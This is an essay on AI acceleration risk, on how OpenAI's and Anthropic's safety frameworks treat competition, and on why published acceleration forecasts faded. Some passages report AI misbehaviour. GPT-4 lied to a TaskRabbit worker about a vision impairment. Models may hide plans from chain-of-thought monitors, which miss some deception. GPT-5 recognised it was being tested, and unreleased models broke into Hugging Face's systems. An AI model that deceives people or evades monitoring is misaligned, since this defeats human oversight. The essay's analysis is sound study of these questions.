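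The delay probably did little to slow competitors. They had known since March that the feature worked, so the delay could only postpone their loss of customers and limit how many of the model's answers they could collect. Postponing the whole launch could also have kept the demonstration from them. The image feature is therefore a poor test of the forecasters' prediction, but it does show that OpenAI could hold back a valuable product for half a year when it thought the product needed more work.

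In a footnote to the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI listed other areas of the GPT-4 assessment that also applied to GPT-4V, such as weapons development and self-replication, but it didn't list acceleration. It said that adding images made little difference to the model's capabilities in the areas it named, but this wouldn't have been a good reason to leave out acceleration. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that some people saw image input and similar additions as a key frontier in AI research, and competitors who agreed would have had a reason to respond.

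### Competitors as test scores

The later cards mention rivals mostly when OpenAI or an outside tester compared their models with OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 89.4 percent of the questions on a medical exam correctly, while Google's specialized models Med-Gemini and Med-PaLM 2 scored 84.0 and 79.7 percent. A Google researcher could learn from this that a general model could now beat models specially trained for medicine. OpenAI presented the result as evidence about health care and didn't consider what it might teach a competitor.

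OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4o performed as well as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, ran much faster, and cost business customers half as much. Competitors might well respond by cutting their own prices or releasing a new model sooner. The system card does not discuss either possibility.

The GPT-4.5 launch probably did less to spur rivals. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and had no new frontier capabilities compared with the reasoning models it had already released. This is a good reason to expect a small demonstration effect, but OpenAI mentioned it only when discussing whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.5 was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4. A rival that read this might look for similar efficiency gains, even if it wasn't surprised by the model's abilities.

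OpenAI ended the GPT-4.5 card by restating its belief that iterative deployment, or releasing successive models, is the best way to involve other people in AI safety. It still made this argument but no longer included an acceleration assessment, which had been one of the few places where it examined a drawback of iterative deployment.

### When rivals can buy a model that does AI research

The cards for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all include tests of whether the model can do the work of AI researchers. In the hardest of the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI gave the model 20 problems that had each held up a major project at the company for at least a day. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 2 percent, the best result of any model tested. METR, which spent three weeks evaluating the same version, thought it was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.

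A model well below that tenfold mark could still affect a race, since a developer whose researchers worked twice as fast would soon pull ahead. METR was looking for catastrophic risks, and its conclusion doesn't rule out smaller effects.

These tests also bear on acceleration risk in a way that OpenAI didn't discuss. Unless the terms of sale prevent it, a competitor can pay for a released model and have it write code or look for faults in a training run. OpenAI's researchers could use the model whether or not the company released it, but rivals would get the same help only if it did. If a model is good at AI research, this could become one of the most direct ways that releasing it speeds up other developers.

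Releasing GPT-5 probably sped up rivals only modestly, given its score on the hardest problems. But it was the best of OpenAI's models at reproducing code changes made by the company's engineers, and engineers at rival companies presumably do similar work.

METR noted that the risks it had assessed also arise when a developer uses a model internally or when someone steals its weights. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it got access to the model. Rivals who buy the model get no help from it until launch, so an assessment just before launch would still be early enough to prevent that help.

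### Signs of changing standards

OpenAI counted falling safety standards as part of acceleration risk, and the later cards contain some evidence about them, though OpenAI didn't present it that way. More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, but METR and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, assessed it only after the text version was public.

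For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused test questions from its earlier red teaming instead of asking people to attack the new model. METR had seven days with an earlier version of the model. GPT-5 received much more testing. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts, and it gave early access to government institutes in the United States and Britain.

The system cards do not show a steady decline in testing. OpenAI said it chose the older questions for GPT-4.5 because models still did badly enough on them for the results to be informative. GPT-4.5 was also weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities, which is a reasonable excuse for lighter testing. We would need to know how much testing OpenAI had planned before its rivals' latest launches to tell whether competition had shortened it.

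The range of subjects in the cards narrowed more clearly. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI discussed both economic impacts and acceleration as risks. In the GPT-4o card, it mentioned economic impacts among the possible effects on society and encouraged further research on them, but the effects it examined were emotional reliance on the model, health, scientific work and the quality of the model's answers in African languages. The GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 cards have no section on effects on society, though the GPT-5 card includes some related subjects, such as the accuracy of health advice and the model's tendency to flatter users. OpenAI can measure these by running the model and grading its answers, but it couldn't measure a competitor's reaction to a launch that way.

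### Hidden reasoning and protection against copying

OpenAI considered competitors when it decided what users of its reasoning models could see. The o1 models, whose system card OpenAI (2024) published in December, write out a chain of thought before they answer, working through the problem step by step. ChatGPT users see only a summary of it.

*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article about the models, says OpenAI hid their reasoning to avoid exposing information that users hadn't asked for, to stop users from trying to control the reasoning, and to keep competitors from seeing how it worked. OpenAI itself cited "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

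There is also a serious safety argument for hiding the model's reasoning. If customers could read it, OpenAI would face pressure to train the model to keep it polite and within the company's content rules. The model might then learn to leave objectionable plans out of its reasoning while still acting on them, and OpenAI would lose a way to detect those plans. OpenAI later assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning.

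A commenter on an internet forum objected that OpenAI could have had another model check each chain of thought and hide only those that broke its rules. This would avoid the training pressure and let users read the rest. But such checks miss things. When OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for deception in its models' reasoning, the monitor caught an estimated 84 percent of cases. A company that sells to hundreds of millions of people might not accept a filter that misses about one in six.

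The safety argument still seems to justify hiding only some of the text, so the wish to keep it from competitors better explains the complete ban, though both reasons are probably sincere.

Hiding the reasoning also makes outside scrutiny harder. OpenAI let METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning and gave Apollo Research limited access. METR found that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested, and in one case correctly identified the test. Researchers without an agreement with OpenAI couldn't have discovered this by reading the model's reasoning. The issue has since become more pressing, because OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

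For a rival, chains of thought would probably be better training material than answers alone, because they include the reasoning steps. Even a rival with a stronger model might benefit from them. OpenAI wrote that training GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models improved its grasp of nuance and made its conversation more natural. Restricting access to a weaker model's output could therefore slow a rival that is already ahead in some respects, as well as those trying to catch up.

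OpenAI also gave mixed reasons for protecting GPT-5's weights. In a section on preventing biological and chemical attacks, it described its security measures as a defense against the theft of "sensitive intellectual property". Anyone who stole a version without the usual refusals could use it without OpenAI's monitoring. The same theft would give a competitor the whole model, so better security helps prevent both misuse and copying by rivals.

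OpenAI gave only a safety reason for other measures. It said it might require companies that build on GPT-5 to provide payment or identity information, and it asked them to label requests from different end users so that it could find anyone seeking help with biological weapons. These checks would also make it harder for a competitor to collect millions of answers through anonymous accounts. OpenAI didn't mention this benefit in the system card, and the checks would make sense without it.

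### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI restricted Astra more tightly than its earlier models. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI limited it to defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, and blocked it from writing programs that exploit them. The company planned to give trusted users in a program called Daybreak access to more advanced functions later. It had delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, after earlier unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

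Anthropic and Google have similar arrangements. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum Group, describes Anthropic's program, Glasswing, and a Google program that gives vetted defenders access to a model called Flash Cyber. It claims that the three companies reached the same conclusion independently, which is hard to know because each could see what the others were doing. They may have responded to the same danger, or one company's caution may have made it easier for the others to be cautious, as happened to some extent with GPT-2.

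These restrictions are reportedly meant to stop criminals or hostile states from using the models to attack computer systems. Concern about speeding up competitors doesn't seem to have played a part, whereas Amodei gave it as a reason Anthropic held back Claude in 2022.

A restriction meant to stop hackers can also limit how much a release helps rivals, but the release may still speed them up in other ways. Competitors can't easily train on exploits that Astra refuses to write. They still know that a model can write such exploits, and the published scores show how well. Astra scored 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on another called ExploitGym, according to Android Central. OpenAI also kept selling the model for other work, so rivals could still lose customers to it.

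The restrictions make it harder for outsiders to judge rivals' progress. Futurum Group pointed out that the models businesses can buy are now deliberately a step behind the developers' own. A forecaster who compared products on sale to estimate one company's lead in capability could be wrong by months in either direction.

Safety measures can also put a developer at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it would monitor Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers had it use tools, and that the monitoring required significant computing power. A competitor that skipped it could offer a similar model more cheaply, which is the kind of pressure Askell and her colleagues described in 2019.

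### When rivals will catch up and what speeds them up

A developer that gives defenders early access to a model has to estimate when someone else will build an equally capable model and release it with fewer limits, because that date determines how long defenders have to repair their software. For GPT-4, OpenAI asked its forecasters a different question, which was whether its own announcement would bring that date closer.

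Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a model it had heard nothing about. The developer tells defenders they have a year, which is correct only if it doesn't announce the model. It then announces the model with impressive test scores. If the rival works one and a half times as fast after seeing the scores, it will match the model in eight months (12/1.5). The developer has cut the defenders' time by a third without giving the public any access to the model.

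The developer would find it hard to help defenders in complete secrecy. Thousands of software companies may need to make repairs, and they are more likely to act quickly if they know how serious the danger is. Some of their employees would talk, and a sudden wave of security updates would attract attention anyway. The developer could still announce that a serious threat exists without giving exact scores or explaining how it trained the model. How much time this would save depends on whether rivals already believe such a model is possible. If they do, the announcement won't surprise them much, and the defenders will have nearly the full year.

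## How do safety frameworks and laws treat competition between developers?

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both contain competitor clauses, which let the developer change its safeguards in response to rivals' actions. Neither framework requires the developer to estimate how its own releases will affect rivals, though OpenAI tried to do this for GPT-4.

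### From a test result to a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing those thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

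Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has reached a threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is "High" if it can automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies this definition to GPT-6 Astra.

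OpenAI's staff also write a Safeguards Report for a model that has reached a threshold. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can recommend a launch, further evaluation or different release conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

Concern about rivals could affect this process at several points, but OpenAI hasn't provided for it at any of them. The framework covers only launches with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. ChatGPT probably wouldn't have qualified in 2022, even though it helped start a race. For launches that qualify, the Safeguards Report covers harm done with OpenAI's own model, either by a malicious user or by the model acting on its own. It leaves out harm that a competitor's model might do if the competitor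 cut its testing to keep up.

OpenAI's advisory group looks at competitors' models when it estimates the risk that would exist without OpenAI's launch. If a rival is already selling a model that helps hackers, a similar model from OpenAI adds less danger. OpenAI's leaders could also consider how rivals might react when they make the final decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, so outsiders might find out if concern about rivals' reactions ever stopped one.

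### OpenAI's criteria applied to acceleration risk

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Whether the risk of speeding up rivals meets these criteria depends partly on whether the harm is the decline in safety standards or a disaster that a hastily released model causes later.

| Criterion | OpenAI's definition, in brief | If the harm is lower safety standards | If the harm is a later disaster |
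|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Frontier AI enables an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Partly: competitors rushed after ChatGPT, but rushing is only a step toward severe harm | Yes, though the path has several steps |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities closely track the potential for harm | No | No |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Yes |
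| Net new | Impossible with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI | No: companies cut corners long before AI | Yes, if only a frontier model could cause it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Mostly no: a company can restore its tests, though it can't recover lost time | Yes |

The risk that releasing a model speeds up rivals doesn't meet the measurability criterion in OpenAI's framework. The criterion calls for capability evaluations, and OpenAI can't learn how competitors will react by testing its own model. Forecasts of how competitors would react to a release are a kind of measurement, but they aren't capability evaluations.

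OpenAI is more flexible about AI self-improvement. One sign that a model has reached the Critical threshold in that category is that OpenAI's progress has been several times faster than in 2024 for several months. This evidence has to come from the company's own history, because no test of a model could provide it. OpenAI could similarly record how often competitors launch models, or whether they publish safety results on launch day. That record would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI knows much more about why its own research has sped up than about why a competitor's has.

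The framework also lists "research categories", which are capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI watches some of them because they could undermine its other safeguards. Racing could undermine those safeguards too, but everything on the list is something a model might do, such as copying itself or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, while acceleration risk depends on how people at other companies respond.

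Persuasion is a closer parallel. OpenAI stopped tracking it in this version, arguing that many of the problems with persuasive AI need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and it could easily make the same argument about racing.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". This leaves out risks such as acceleration. Still, the restriction is practical, because staff can more easily insist on a delay when a model has crossed a line agreed on beforehand than when they have a general worry about the industry. OpenAI is not alone in this approach, and acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly inspired its criteria.

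The 2023 version of the framework was broader in some ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals", and it explicitly included existential risk. The 2025 version specifies thousands of people instead of "many individuals". OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories. It split up the earlier model autonomy category and made self-improvement a separate tracked category.

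### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic says it made this commitment whether or not other developers did the same. The company changed many details in 2024 and 2025, including its thresholds and how often it tested its models, but kept the basic promise.

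Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

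*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes another justification for the new policy. Under the old one, reaching a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

This incentive was probably real. Two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company in that position might well decide that its models were below the threshold if the alternative were a pause. But Anthropic could have addressed this by keeping its commitment to pause and letting an outside body judge whether a model had reached the threshold.

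The collective action argument has a different weakness. It assumes other developers would keep the same pace whatever Anthropic did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". If that is right, Anthropic's rivals would have less reason to hurry during a pause, and the pause would achieve more than the argument implies. Rivals may slow down considerably if they mostly react to Anthropic, but will hardly slow down if they mostly react to one another.

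Critics on an online forum argued that Anthropic could have said from the beginning that its promise depended on other companies' behavior, and that people had reasonably understood the promise as unconditional.

### What Anthropic still promises about its competitors

An appendix to the July 2026 policy describes three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

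If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release for as long as this takes, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. In that case, it will delay its own work until it can at least match those precautions.

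The last commitment applies more widely. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

None of this commits Anthropic to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. That situation is easy to imagine and may be the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it remains free not to.

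The policy also doesn't define a "significant lead". Suppose Anthropic took this to mean more than three months and judged that it was 12 months ahead. If rivals learned nothing about its model, the commitment to delay could last up to nine months, until they were three months behind. If they learned of the model at once and this made them work one and a half times as fast, they would match it in eight months (12/1.5). The lead would shrink to three months after five months, and Anthropic could then release the model without having made its safety argument.

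Some of Anthropic's other commitments make secrecy difficult. If it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of those risks within 30 days. This is useful to the public, but it also reveals to competitors that such a model exists. Although Anthropic can withhold some details, such as its training methods, the announcement could have much the same demonstration effect as a launch.

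Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses the danger from misaligned models through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The policy does not require a comparable argument about how a release affects other developers.

Anthropic must discuss its competitors in one case. If it judges that the risk from the whole industry's AI systems is high, and defends its decision to continue partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to that risk, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit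 Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

This analysis covers what competitors' models can do and how well those companies protect them. It would be a natural place to ask whether Anthropic's own releases are speeding up those competitors, since that would add to the risk from Anthropic's decision. Anthropic could include the subject because its reports may discuss any factor relevant to the risk.

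### When a rival's release permits weaker safeguards

In 2023 OpenAI asked how releasing GPT-4 would affect its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers what the company may do after a rival releases something dangerous.

OpenAI's competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't adopt safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed that the other developer did this. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

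Fortune (2025) reported that, under this clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its old policy, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The clause itself mentions only weaker safeguards, but those could make such a release possible.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards can do less to reduce global risk once a similar model is available without them. This argument has some merit. If criminals can get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, they will probably use that one, and OpenAI's restrictions will mostly inconvenience honest customers.

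The obvious objection is that such clauses can ratchet safety standards down. For example, a developer with OpenAI's clause might start with safeguards at 9 on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10. If a competitor launched a similar model with safeguards at 5, the clause would let the developer lower its own to 6. If another company then launched one at 2, the developer could go down to 3. It would still be more careful than each company it reacted to, but its standard would now depend on the least careful developer in the industry. The clause doesn't require it to raise its safeguards again if the others improve.

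If two companies with this clause measured each other's safeguards accurately, they could not lead each other to weaken them, because the more careful company would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's and the less careful one would have no grounds to lower its own. But companies don't publish everything about their safeguards. Suppose both companies' safeguards rate an 8, and each company underestimates the other's by two points. Each thinks the other is at 6 and feels free to drop to 7. Each then thinks the other is at 5 and drops to 6, and so on. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously should prevent the worst of these mistakes, provided it can get the facts.

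The condition about overall risk offers limited protection. Five developers might each conclude that weaker safeguards would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and that this isn't a meaningful increase. If the effects simply add up, the total increase is five points. Each developer would also need to consider whether its decision would lead others to lower their standards. OpenAI gives avoiding a "race to the bottom" as its reason for staying more protective than its rival, but it doesn't describe a method for estimating that danger.

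Anthropic promises to match careful competitors and copy their better safeguards, which could raise its standards, and the appendix has no clause allowing it to go below a fixed level. Anthropic has less need for such a clause because it had already given up the unconditional pledge. OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was making an exception because of a rival, but Anthropic could continue without an exception if it explained its reasoning in a Risk Report.

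### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Both companies have thresholds for AI R&D acceleration. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. One threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of entry-level AI researchers, and the other covered a dramatic acceleration in progress.

In the July 2026 version, a model can meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress can also meet it. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

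Anthropic defines "double" the rate of progress as two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the improvement in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because their experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

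Anthropic also had to decide whether AI would meet the threshold if it only made up for a slowdown. Suppose yearly progress would have fallen from a ninefold gain to a threefold gain without AI's help, but stays ninefold with it. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, since the trend might just continue.

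In November 2026, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR was comparing actual progress with what would have happened without AI, even a full doubling would not be enough by itself to reach the threshold, although the reported figure sounds very close to it.

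The same month, the Swedish news site Techkoll relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). Techkoll connected this with criticism of Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, so the part may well be the one on automated research, though that is only a guess from a second-hand report.

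OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its help, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks instead of about 20. At Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's speed test is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is twofold, although the two companies measure progress slightly differently.

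These thresholds would not cover much of the acceleration that comes from racing. Anthropic excludes a doubling in the pace of progress that comes from more staff or computing power instead of automation. If investors responded to a launch by funding much larger training runs, and the pace doubled as a result, it would not meet the threshold, even though everyone would have as little time to prepare as if automation had caused it.

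The safeguards may also do little to stop a release from helping competitors. At the High level for self-improvement, the only specific safeguard OpenAI lists is better security, which makes the model harder to steal but doesn't stop a rival from buying access to it.

### What the laws require

Governments have begun to regulate some of what these frameworks cover. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The company said its Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires.

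Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU code seems to require a developer to assess how its launches will affect competitors. They mostly concern harm from the developer's own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to address both, has sections on harmful manipulation, loss of control, security, reporting serious incidents and consulting outside experts. Anthropic notes that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using specific thresholds. It is much easier to set thresholds for deaths and financial losses than for a rival's decision to shorten its testing.

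These rules could still reduce acceleration risk indirectly. When a company has to publish its safety practices and report serious incidents, it is harder for it to cut corners unnoticed, and its competitors have less reason to fear that it is doing so. In 2019, Askell and her colleagues explained in much the same way why drug companies don't race to the bottom. The effect depends on the rules covering every serious competitor, which is presumably why Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their rules.

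Another risk is that developers will treat the legal minimum as enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. If he is right, the framework doesn't stop Anthropic from speeding up its own research with a model it never releases.

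In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, two of which address speed directly: speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The other three (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies) would extend what developers already do to some degree. Anthropic was already planning its own policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

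A legal limit on how fast developers can train new models would not require anyone to forecast how a particular launch will affect rivals. If the limit worked, a rival could still respond to a launch by cutting prices or releasing a finished model sooner, but it could not train its next model faster than the law allowed.

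## Why did published assessments of acceleration risk become rare?

OpenAI published an acceleration assessment for GPT-4 and apparently none for later models. Neither OpenAI nor the four people it credited with the forecasting seem to have explained why, so any account of the reasons is a hypothesis.

No developer other than OpenAI appears to have published such an assessment, so the decline is also smaller than the question implies. OpenAI may have had no particular reason for not publishing another. But it evidently meant to continue at the time, because it wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it was "researching and developing more reliable acceleration estimates".

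### Did the work stop, go private or move elsewhere?

Published assessments may have become rare partly because OpenAI moved the subject from its system cards to other documents. It moved AI R&D acceleration to its safety framework, which now sets thresholds for it, but it did not move the discussion of how rivals react to a launch.

The GPT-4 card discusses economic impacts just before acceleration, and OpenAI credited Pamela Mishkin with leading the economic evaluations. She later led an Economic Research team. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who had run OpenAI's policy research and co-wrote the 2019 paper on racing with Askell, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the team was about to move under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Economics largely dropped out of the system cards, but it kept a staff and gained a senior leader. OpenAI never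 named a leader for acceleration forecasting and doesn't seem to have given it a team.

An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, is weak evidence that related work continued in private. It describes a Policy Research team that used many methods to "measure, forecast, and analyze OpenAI's impacts". One of its sample research questions was how different geopolitical actors might anticipate and react to OpenAI's developments. This is close to what the GPT-4 forecasters had to predict, though the actors could be governments instead of companies. But OpenAI may have posted the advertisement before GPT-4 came out, in which case it describes the research that led to the assessment, not a continuation of it.

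Husan Chahal, a researcher on OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the team's work was both "internal facing" and "external facing". Chahal joined in February 2023, according to The Org's *Husan Chahal*, so the remark dates from around the GPT-4 launch or later. It is good evidence that the team did some research for internal use, but not that any of it concerned launches.

Some related research probably continued inside OpenAI for a year or two and then lapsed. This is hard to confirm, because the public record would look the same whether a company had lost interest or was privately commissioning a forecast before every major launch.

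### What had changed by the time of each later card

Three developments could each explain why OpenAI left acceleration out: it adopted a safety framework, GPT-4 lost its lead over other models, and the forecasting staff began to leave. The dates of the later system cards help test these explanations.

| Card | OpenAI's safety framework | GPT-4's lead | The four forecasting staff |
|---|---|---|---|
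| GPT-4V, September 2023 | First version still three months away | Intact | All apparently still at OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | In force | Over | Two had left |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | In force | Over | Two had left |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | In force | Over | Three had left |

None of these three changes can explain why the GPT-4V card had no acceleration section, since none had happened yet. But that card covered one new feature of a model whose launch OpenAI had assessed six months earlier, so the omission may not mean much. GPT-4o is a better test because it was a new model. All three changes had happened by its release, though, so the dates can't show which of them mattered.

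### A framework built on tests of models

OpenAI's safety framework gave its staff a fixed list of things to find out before a launch. Under the rule OpenAI published with the GPT-4o card, it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. A forecast about competitors could not change a model's score, so even a very alarming one would have had no formal effect on the launch. Acceleration risk also fails to meet criteria in the 2025 version of the framework.

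If the framework caused the decline, coverage of other subjects that don't depend on testing a model should have shrunk at about the same time, while model testing grew. This is roughly what happened, as economic impacts faded from the cards and tests of coding, biology and AI research multiplied.

The GPT-4 system card describes a good example of a test that lasted. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help. ARC gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, and hiring people through the website TaskRabbit. In one case the model persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

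This work was about as preliminary as the acceleration forecasts. ARC could not test the final version of GPT-4 or train it further for the tasks, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require both. But ARC, unlike the forecasters, was testing a model and could repeat its tests on the next one. Its evaluation team became METR, which tested OpenAI's later models.

The weakness of this explanation is that a framework only sets the minimum to cover. OpenAI could still add other subjects, as it did with emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card. The framework made an acceleration section optional, so one would appear only if somebody at OpenAI wanted to include it.

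### What happened to the forecasting staff

Two of the four people OpenAI credited with acceleration forecasting left within about a year of the GPT-4 launch. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024. Cullen O'Keefe appears to have resigned the same month after more than four years on the governance team, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*, based on his LinkedIn profile. He is now managing director of research at LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI.

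Sarah Shoker, who stayed longer, wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that she led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and then joined two other teams before leaving in June 2025. She started at OpenAI in 2021, so she probably stopped leading the team in 2024 or a little later.

Alan Hickey may still be at OpenAI. His Lawfare contributor biography lists him on the Geopolitics Team, where he studied topics including "global competition dynamics". By March 2026 he was on OpenAI's Cybersecurity Policy and Insights team, according to LLMpeople, a small online directory whose entry for him could easily be out of date.

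Nobody seems to have announced that OpenAI closed the Geopolitics Team. Its leader and at least one of its researchers apparently moved to other teams, which often happens when a company closes a team but also happens in an ordinary reorganization.

The Geopolitics Team was part of Policy Research, according to Chahal. Brundage led Policy Research and later the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI. He wrote that his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program and drove the company's "first several" system cards.

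The department responsible for the GPT-4 card therefore probably employed at least two of the people who worked on the acceleration forecasts. This may be why the card had an acceleration section, since staff who worried about racing could include their findings without persuading another department that the subject belonged there.

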